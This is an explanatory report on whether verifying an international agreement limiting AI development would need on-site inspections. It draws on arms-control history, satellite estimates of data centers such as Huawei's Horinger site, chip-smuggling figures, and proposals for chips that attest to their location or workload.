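# Would verifying an international AI agreement require on-site inspections?

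## What an AI agreement would have to check, and how arms treaties were checked

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement, which is separate from punishing violations. The possible ways to verify an agreement limiting or halting advanced AI range from satellite pictures, which need nobody's permission, to reports that AI chips might send about themselves, to on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a data center or chip plant. Governments have historically been slow to let inspectors in, so it matters how much less intrusive methods can verify, which depends on what the agreement forbids.

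As of December 2026, no international agreement sets a binding limit on AI development that anyone could verify. In September, after weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), the United States and China agreed at a summit to open a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on risks. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

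### Three kinds of agreement, two tasks

The mildest agreement would require states to declare large training runs, the long computations that create a new model. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through an example in which the United States and China must announce any run above a set amount of computation and submit it to monitoring. Development would continue, and each side would get warning of what the other was about to build. A stricter agreement would cap the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, or halt training altogether. A third kind would restrict how people use finished models instead of limiting training, for instance by keeping AI out of nuclear command or requiring safety tests before wide release.

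The agreement Trump and Xi reached in November restricts how AI is used, and restrictions on use are the hardest to check. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running one copy takes comparatively little computing. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) expect it to be extremely difficult to detect which computers are running a copy.

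Much of the checking is the same whatever the rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reduce it to two tasks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. The verifier must show that a state used its declared computing as declared, and that the state is making no large use of undeclared computing. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

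A declaration may be false, or it may accurately describe something the agreement forbids. The verifier therefore has to confirm that the recorded computation is the one that took place, and then test the model, data or code against the rule. Undeclared computing could take place during unreported hours at a known data center or in an unreported building.

A competent cheater will choose whichever opening is least well guarded. Suppose a regime had a 90 percent chance of spotting a falsified log and a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site. Its chance of catching a serious violation would be about 30 percent, and better log-checking would do nothing to raise it. (The arithmetic is approximate, as Baker and colleagues point out, since a state might also spread a violation thinly over several openings.)

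How much each task matters depends on the agreement. If states only have to declare their training runs, any undeclared run is a violation, wherever it took place. Under a cap, a state could also train a forbidden model in a declared building and log the work as ordinary customer traffic. A rule on use may require someone to examine what people asked a model to do and what it produced, which is far more sensitive than counting machines.

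Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

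### Why the proposals watch chips

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, which a verifier could in principle try to track. Sastry and colleagues prefer tracking computing power, partly because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because a leading training run needs a large data center full of specialized chips, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. It is excludable because whoever holds the chips can cut off a user, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, as the US government found when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Computing power is quantifiable because people can count chips and measure their speeds.

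The fourth property is concentrated supply. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips made with the most advanced processes, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues warn that this could change, and that American export controls give others a reason to build a supply chain without American parts.

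These properties help much more with finding and counting chips than with learning what the chips did. A verifier can know that a building holds 50,000 chips without knowing whether they were used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Any FLOP limit would also need regular revision, because as algorithms improve, a training run below the limit can produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computing at the time of use, without a new training run.

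The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense-policy institute, calls it a category error to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" methods to AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the rivalry over it is about industrial inputs such as computing, factories, talent and energy (NIPP 2026). This seems right about AI models, which nobody can usefully count. The objection is weaker for chips, which can be counted and come from a small number of factories. But the dual-use problem behind it is real, and has caused arms talks to fail before.

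*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation each one needs. A state can use national technical means alone, which include remote sensing, encouraging whistleblowers, and monitoring energy use, customs records and payments. Access-dependent methods are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which the host state has to permit. Hardware-dependent methods require manufacturers to build monitoring into the hardware, such as chips that report their location or flag a forbidden use. A state could evade each kind, for example by putting a data center inside a power plant, doctoring the logs before inspectors arrive or making a chip report a false location.

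### How arms treaties handled it

Arms control has decades of practice with satellites and inspectors, but there is little precedent for chips that report how their owners use them. The closest precedent Wasil and colleagues found is a commercial product, a line of Nvidia graphics cards that could detect when someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban would require inspectors, who could also spy. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The negotiators also disagreed over procedures and treaty language,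 and they never reached a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed inspectors.

The strategic arms agreements of the early 1970s limited things that each side could see for itself. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which succeeded, with similar talks on a proposed freeze in 1964, which failed. They attribute the difference to satellites. By the time of SALT I, each country could use satellites to watch the other's missile silos, which stay in one place.

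Mobile missiles can be moved, often at night, so satellites were no longer enough when the United States and the Soviet Union set out in the 1980s to abolish their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American plants on those terms and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. In the much narrower version that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States asked for access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Both sides understood that some cheating could go undetected, but they judged the risk small enough to accept.

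Later treaties made inspection more regular. START I provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities, and New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues think these inspections could be a model for inspecting data centers, because they were few and highly structured, and mostly involved counting warheads on a missile, nuclear weapons on a bomber, and launchers converted or destroyed.

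That model is no longer in operation. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine in February 2022, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty itself expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the limits, but the United States did not take up the offer, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian daily Kommersant. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reported that by late September the two countries had no nuclear arms control treaty in force and had not begun talks on a replacement.

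Two multilateral systems still operate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, puts uniquely numbered, tamper-evident seals on that material and examines them on its visits. It also uses remote monitoring. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors tour plants that make toxic chemicals and check their records, paying more attention to the more dangerous substances. The convention also allows a party that suspects a violation to request a challenge inspection at short notice. Challenge inspections may matter more for AI than routine visits, because a hidden data center would not be on the list of sites to visit.

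### Assurance and secrets

Coe and Vaynman have a general explanation for this record. The access that shows a state is complying also shows other things, which an adversary could use in a war or an arms race. They express it as a bargaining model in which one state might arm secretly while the other watches and can retaliate. If the watcher has only its own satellites and spies, a deal is possible when

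δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, W − V is how much better off the cheater would be after success than after punishment, and k is the effort's cost. The left side is the deterrent. It multiplies S, the benefit both sides get from having a deal, by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the effort succeeds and everyone can see the result or because the watcher detects it earlier, with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future.

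Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that δ is nearly one, k is negligible, λ is 0.1, W − V is 50 and S is 10. The temptation is then worth 5 and the deterrent 1 + 9τ, so the watcher needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting an unfinished effort. If satellites provide only a 30 percent chance, the two states cannot have a deal without some form of access.

Opening up raises τ, but it also improves the watcher's prospects in a conflict. Past some point, the watcher would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. The watcher needs a minimum level of openness to be reassured, and the watched state is safe only up to a maximum level. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even if both governments would prefer one.

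Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest case. Its government had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the security office that hid weapons work. That office also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

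The great powers faced a version of this problem between the world wars. They limited battleships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build in plain view. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only intrusive inspection could have shown which it was making. A large data center is as hard to hide as a battleship under construction, but its use is about as hard to determine from outside as an aircraft factory's.

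Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics than on secrets as an obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have an argument only because tolerable inspections are not enough to satisfy them. Daley, drawing on the historian Nancy Gallagher, gives politics a larger role than they do. Opponents of a complete test ban stressed that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but whether it was practical depended on assumptions about geology and construction, and each camp chose the assumptions that suited it. The 1963 haggling over the number of inspections arguably fits this account better, because a government that has already agreed to three inspections is probably not keeping a secret that only the seventh would expose.

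Daley thinks these difficulties would reinforce one another in AI. To confirm that a run stayed under a threshold, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the workload itself. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing and which sites do national-security work. The inspected state would withhold data for fear of this, leaving doubts about its compliance. Domestic critics would use those doubts to demand more access, which would renew the state's fear. Better analysis software would not necessarily help, because it would also extract more secrets from the same data, including data stored years earlier.

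As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that it reports compliance separately from everything else and lets the inspected party check what the monitor collected and kept. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. The INF sensor is an encouraging precedent, but it only had to recognize a type of missile, which is easier than distinguishing AI training from ordinary use when both can run on the same chips.

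Filtering, like any other monitoring technology, also can't give a government a reason to warn its rival if that government believes a lead in AI will be decisive and lasting.

### An IAEA for AI

Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by inspecting on site and reporting only whether the state was complying. This is part of the appeal of an "IAEA for AI", a standing agency that would inspect data centers as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants.

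A fair amount of nuclear verification carries over to AI. Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, because both are slow, expensive and dependent on an input that is hard to make. Much of nuclear safeguarding is keeping records of who made the material, where it went and what became of it, and serial numbers, seals and visits could help track chips in a similar way. Chip production has even tighter bottlenecks. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while some steps in chip production depend on a single company. Baker and colleagues adapted their verification tasks from a framework that the IAEA uses.

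AI chips lack the physical properties that help inspectors track and assess uranium. Uranium is radioactive, so border detectors can find it and inspectors can match its emissions to its precise chemical properties, whereas a chip in a crate emits nothing. The enrichment level of a uranium sample also narrows down what the material is for, but a chip bears no comparable mark of its use. Counting every chip in a building correctly would help an agency search for undeclared computing, but it would still have to work out what the declared chips had been running. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that monitoring workloads with the techniques then available was probably too intrusive for states to accept.

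A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can also be stolen, and someone with moderate expertise who obtains a copy can skip the expensive training. Nuclear safeguards have no obvious counterpart to this problem, because the material for a nuclear weapon is so hard to get that knowing the design has rarely been enough to build one. An AI inspectorate whose staff or equipment could reach the weights would itself be a target for thieves.

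Trust in the agency would matter as much as its instruments, and the UN inspectors in Iraq set a poor precedent for such trust. Even a trusted agency may have to stay out of some sites. According to Coe and Vaynman, the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb, because visits there would have given the United States targeting information. In an AI agreement, the equivalent sites would be the data centers that serve armed forces and intelligence agencies.

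## What can be seen from outside a country

A large AI data center is hard to hide from satellites. It takes years to build and needs a lot of cooling equipment, usually outdoors or on the roof, because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat. Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a meter across. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are especially promising, since a computing site that looks like an ordinary warehouse would still give off heat. A state could weaken both the visible and the infrared evidence by building underground or releasing the heat into a large body of water.

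### Sizing a data center from orbit

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power for its computers.

The analysts followed the site from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land. They excluded its northern zone, which never got enough cooling for AI work. To tell when a building had started running, they looked for spinning cooling-tower fans, which leave colored smears in satellite images because the camera records different colors a moment apart. In March 2026 they could see water vapor above the first building but none above a second, where a crane was still standing. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. The analysts estimated the site's power supply from its cooling equipment,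 then its computing capacity from that power supply and the chips Huawei had probably installed.

Some of the evidence came from reports on the ground. Epoch AI expects another building to open in late December, partly because the local government announced that it had filed the completion papers. Its projection for a later building starts from a reported capacity of 100,000 chips and scales that down according to the share of racks reportedly in use in the area. A government that wanted to hide a site would presumably not publish such information.

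Estimating computing from power is the weakest step, because the result depends on which chips a site uses. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger has 18 percent of that power but only 7 percent of the computing, because its Huawei chips are less efficient. An analyst who assumed that Horinger used the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch AI's figure.

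Satellite images can still show that a claim is false. At an earlier stage of Colossus 2's construction, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the site appeared to have cooling for only 350 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using imagery to independently check permits and company statements, and as one of several tools for verifying a future AI agreement.

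Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI discovers data centers mostly through company announcements, news, social media and existing databases, as well as satellite images. In early 2025, an earlier dataset of public information covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing clusters by computing power, and Epoch AI described the dataset's coverage of Chinese companies as particularly poor. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, but they still need some idea of where to look. Nuclear inspectors also depend partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared facilities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

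### How small a site could be

A verifier could also use electricity consumption to find a data center and estimate its size. It could get the figures by spying on a country's grid or, with permission, by installing meters. Economists have similarly compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth to judge whether officials had exaggerated that growth. Wasil and colleagues think that a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's energy use would allow a rough estimate of how much computation it had done, but that this might catch only large violations.

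If each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 of them would draw 140 MW, nearly as much as Horinger's computers. A site with 1,000 would draw 1.4 MW, about as much as 1,200 American homes, and would be easy to mistake for an ordinary commercial user. The 1.4 kilowatts is twice the chip's rated power of about 700 watts, to allow for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. For comparison, Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 and 2.1 at Horinger, before cooling.

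The small site could still do a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If the chips average a fifth of that in practice, then

1,000 chips × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.2 ≈ 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At that rate the site would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Training the most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP, which the site could reach in less than ten months.

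How much a secret site with 1,000 chips matters depends on how much computation others are using. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computation used to train the most notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If leading training runs have kept to that pace since 2024, they are now about 17 times larger, and such a site would be far behind. Under a low cap or a complete halt, though, the same site could produce a forbidden model. A state could also run many such sites, although training one model across all of them would be harder than training it in one place.

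### Following chips, money and people

Trade records could show that a country has more chips than its known data centers need. Customs officers record shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, and a surge in imports would suggest that someone was building an undeclared site. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and domestic production figures to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Under the United States' Blue Lantern program, officials already investigate buyers of American defense goods before and after shipment. Import records are less useful against a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does.

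They also miss smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had nevertheless brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even the low figure is more than three times what Horinger has now. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling went undetected, or how many of the chips that went missing elsewhere ended up in China. This smuggling happened while the United States, the world's leading chip power, was trying to keep count of the chips, and one American company supplied most of them.

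ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats the question in its title as unanswered and calls for rules requiring sellers to find out who their customers are. It expresses hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate.

Financial intelligence has a similar weakness. Banks could flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, and investigators could compare the payments with customs data. American banks already file reports on suspicious transactions, and in the early 2010s one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and to the seizure of more than $100 million. But a buyer can hide behind shell companies, and a government that pays its own chipmaker may leave no record at any foreign bank.

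People inside a project can reveal what satellites and records can't, such as what the chips are used for. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding informants and giving them legal protection and secure ways to report. They model this on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds shared $83 million. This approach may not work as well for a secret state project, because the government can keep the staff small and cut them off from outsiders.

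Spying and hacking don't depend on insiders coming forward. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and deploy unilateral ways of monitoring AI computing, which suggests it considers present methods inadequate. A government might also be unable to share evidence gathered this way with other parties without exposing the source.

### Which agreements this could support

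Outside observation would work best for verifying limits on data center construction. If states agreed not to build data centers above 100 MW, or to stop expanding existing ones, satellite images could reveal most serious violations, probably before the building opened. States could also use the images to check whether another country had left large sites off its declared list. A complete shutdown of those sites would be visible too, because their cooling would stop.

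A limit on training is harder to check from outside. Horinger's chips have a combined rated speed of 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second, so the site could do at most about 4 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. An outside observer would therefore know that the site could break a cap of, say, 10^26 FLOP per training run, but could not tell from its cooling fans whether it had done so. The same problem arises with a halt on training that still allows the use of existing models, or a rule that states must declare their training runs. Only intelligence from inside a project would help with restrictions on use.

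### Deterrence by espionage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could rely on such intelligence. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive lead in AI or risk losing control of it. States would watch each other's leading projects, mainly by espionage, and threaten to sabotage any that went too far, with cyberattacks at first and physical strikes on data centers if necessary. Each state would hold back its own projects because it expected the others to carry out that threat.

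MAIM's reliance on spying has clear advantages. It requires neither inspectors nor a treaty, and in Coe and Vaynman's terms, better spying raises the chance of detection without requiring the other side to open up. MAIM also requires less precision than a treaty, which could require proof that a training run exceeded a particular number of operations. Under MAIM, a government only has to fear that its rivals would notice a bid for dominance. Such a bid would probably involve its largest data centers and many researchers and engineers, any of whom might talk or have their phone hacked.

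The main doubt is whether anyone could recognize when to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this doubt about "mutually assured compute destruction", a close relative of MAIM proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). That scenario recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, under which each could destroy the other's AI computing but would lose its own as a result. The critic points out that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal, because radar stations can detect missiles after launch and both sides know it. For AI, the equivalent warning would require a panel of experts who often disagree to agree that something dangerous might be happening. Governments would then suspect that a rival might destroy both sides' computing for some unrelated reason. China might do so, for example, if its economy depended less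 on AI chips than America's did.

The threshold is a problem even when everything can be observed. In one episode of *AI 2040*, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Everybody knows about the work because all AI research is public by then. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other over the phone. The critic objects that an agreement is supposed to provide a better procedure.

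In reply, the scenario's team said that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. They said that openness combined with deterrence would significantly improve on the present, even if states had to muddle through case by case. That is a fair reason to try the scheme, but it doesn't address the missing launch signal. Hendrycks has said that about a third of the discussion of MAIM concerns verification and how several states could carry it out together, so MAIM doesn't rely on espionage alone either. It seems most plausible as a way to discourage a very large, fast-moving project, and least plausible as a way to enforce a cap.

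### How much computing could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project expects that the two countries in its proposed deal could find all but 1.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario. Most chips are in giant data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and auditors in the factories would make sure that new chips went only to licensed sites.

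This is much more than a country could do from outside, because it assumes that both governments open their companies' books and let auditors in. Customer records also show who first bought a chip, and smugglers falsify that information. Epoch AI's smuggling figures are so uncertain that 1.5 percent looks optimistic unless both governments cooperate fully, which a government planning to cheat would not do.

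In the version of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That is still six times Horinger's present capacity. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the project would need about 425 MW before cooling. To escape notice, China would have to spread it over many sites or use much more efficient chips.

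The team expects a secret project to progress slowly because it would be short of computing power. In a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one member put its resources at about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the deal. The team's best guess was a 10 percent chance that the project would produce AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and around a 50 percent chance that the deal itself would collapse or badly degrade by then.

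Some readers doubted that a secret project would progress so slowly, since it could copy every algorithm that the deal required others to publish. The team answered that computing power drives much of the progress, and that the deal would steer legal development toward larger training runs partly to give cheaters less to copy. Alexander accepts that this only works for a time. He writes that once people can train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, a few scattered machines would be enough to cheat.

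The danger from hidden chips also depends on how strict the agreement is. *AI 2040* proposes letting legal AI keep improving, so a secret project would compete with much better-equipped rivals. It acknowledges that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under this plan but might give it a real one if everyone else had shut down.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt, would prefer tracking chips to searching for secret sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips "the fundamental substrate of AI development". A secret building could be anywhere, so failing to find one proves little. Because so few factories make chips, a verifier can start with a known total and notice that some are missing without knowing where they went. The count would be least reliable for chips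 sold before it began. Keeping it up to date would require regular visits to the chips or having them transmit their locations.

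## What chips can report about themselves

An attestation is a chip's signed report about itself, such as where it is or what it has run. How much a foreign government could rely on an attestation depends mostly on whether the chip's owner can extract a secret key from the chip.

### How attestation works

At the factory, the manufacturer stores a private key in each chip and records a matching public key. The private key is a long secret number that is never supposed to leave the chip. To request a report, a verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs a message containing the fingerprint, the random number and any other facts the verifier wants. With the public key, the verifier can confirm which chip signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The fingerprint shows whether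 the chip is running approved firmware, and the random number prevents the owner from sending in an old report.

Someone who extracts a chip's private key can use it to sign any message on any computer, so the verifier could receive a correctly signed report that is false about where the chip is and what it is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the MIRI study, treats this as the main security problem for chips that report their location. If every chip has its own key, a cheater who needs 10,000 chips has to extract 10,000 keys, which would be slow but probably not too slow for a government.

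Keys have proved easier to extract than manufacturers hoped. In October 2025, American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. The keys included some that Intel processors use for attestation, and the researchers showed that forged reports could also undermine a security feature of Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a state always has in data centers it runs itself.

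### Proposals to build verification into chips

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware. It pointed out that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features. Apple uses these features to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

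The proposal has two parts, verification and an operating license. Verification would use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of the chip that protects the code and data inside it from the chip's owner. A developer could use it to prove how much computation a training run used, or which dataset it used, without handing over the data. That would suit an agreement that caps training runs or requires states to declare them. The operating license is a code that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Without a current license, a security module would stop the chip from working.

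CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. It described an intermediate stage at which chips would be tamper-evident, meaning that any interference would leave permanent marks. Someone would have to check for these marks, so CNAS thought this stage would be sufficient where occasional physical inspections were possible. Fully tamper-proof chips would reduce the need for inspections, but CNAS's plan still included tracking of chip ownership and "some form of inspections", where required, to ensure that nobody had tampered with the chips.

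*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues published the same month, focused on limiting what exported chips could do. One of its mechanisms, offline licensing, would let a chip perform a set amount of processing before its owner needed a new license. The other, the fixed set, would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a particular group of other chips, so that a buyer could not combine many small purchases into a supercomputer. Under a treaty, the licenses issued would cap a country's total computing, and the fixed sets would make large training runs harder. RAND offered both as ideas for development. They would become less useful as developers get better at training one model across many separate clusters, which the MIRI study predicts.

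The blogger struct (2024) compared the RAND and CNAS designs to digital rights management, the locks that media companies put on films and games. The comparison is fair but not very encouraging, because determined people have broken many of those locks on machines they owned.

The most ambitious design is meant to physically protect the chip from its owner. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed it in a 2024 interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and three papers in 2025 developed it under the name flexHEG. A second processor beside the AI chip would monitor what goes in and out and check it against agreed rules. It could compare the contents of the AI chip's memory with the declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. Both processors would sit in a sealed enclosure that disables the AI chip if anyone tries to open it. The parties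 could update the rules, which would help if a FLOP limit needed regular revision.

The MIRI study estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In the 2025 papers, flexHEG was still a proposal. Licenses enforced by firmware have a weakness, since an attacker might defeat them at a single point. To address this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each checking separately for a current authorization. The blocks might be much harder to remove, but they would have to wait for new chips.

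### Sampling chips for traces of a training run

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives the chip a smaller role and leaves most of the checking to inspectors. (Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind.) The firmware in each chip would occasionally take a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory and log a cryptographic commitment to it, a short code that doesn't reveal the weights but can be used to check them later. Developers would keep records of each training run detailed enough to show how it produced those weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for every snapshot they found. Shavit also proposes tracking the supply of chips, so that nobody could build up a large stock that inspectors never sample from.

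If a share f of the chips hold evidence of a violation, each randomly chosen chip has a 1 − f chance of holding none. The chance that at least one of n chips holds evidence is therefore

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the chips hold evidence, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one that does. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many chips the country has. In a country with a million chips, 300 checks would probably expose a forbidden run that had left traces on 10,000 of them. A run on only 1,000 chips would leave traces on at most 0.1 percent, and inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips for the same confidence. Sampling is therefore well suited to a high cap on training, but takes much more work under a low cap or a complete halt.

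The formula assumes that the inspectors choose the chips and that the logs have not been falsified. In principle a chip could send its log over a network, but an owner who had replaced the firmware could make it send a false one. Someone therefore needs physical access to the selected chips to confirm that they are the right ones, look for tampering and read the logs. The inspectors could do this at the data center or have the chips sent to a laboratory, but either way the country has to give foreigners access to its hardware. The developer's records need checking too, because a developer might invent a plausible history for a forbidden model. This check would include re-execution, which means running parts of the recorded training again.

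### Checking where a chip is

Location is a much easier thing to report than workload. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t, the distance to the chip is at most

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. A reply after one millisecond means that the chip is within 150 km. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the chip is probably within 100 km. With several servers, the verifier can narrow the area further.

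A cheater cannot make a distant chip look close by slowing down its replies. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, added delay only widens the area where the chip could be, which is itself suspicious. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip for use in Singapore and smugglers have moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A server in Singapore could not get the chip's reply in less than 17 milliseconds. To pass the check, the smugglers would have to extract the chip's key and have a computer in Singapore answer in its place.

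Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best in practice, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that appears in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell most countries apart but not two nearby data centers. The check also cannot show who is using the chip, and that user might be renting it from another country.

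Under an AI agreement, location reports would mainly help find undeclared computing. A chip that stopped reporting might have broken, gone offline or been moved to a secret site. If thousands of chips stopped reporting, someone would probably have to visit their last known address. Chips at some permitted sites might never report, because armed forces and intelligence agencies keep certain computers off outside networks.

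### What companies and lawmakers have done so far

Companies already track chips for their own purposes. Two people told Reuters in 2025 that Alphabet checks the location of its AI chips to protect against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the tool uses data from the servers and their communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

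On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. The operators will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia did not say how many chips it has sold, list the models covered or give a start date, Voltgrid News reported. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. So the company that knows these chips most directly is not relying on remote reports alone, even with customers who have agreed to be tracked.

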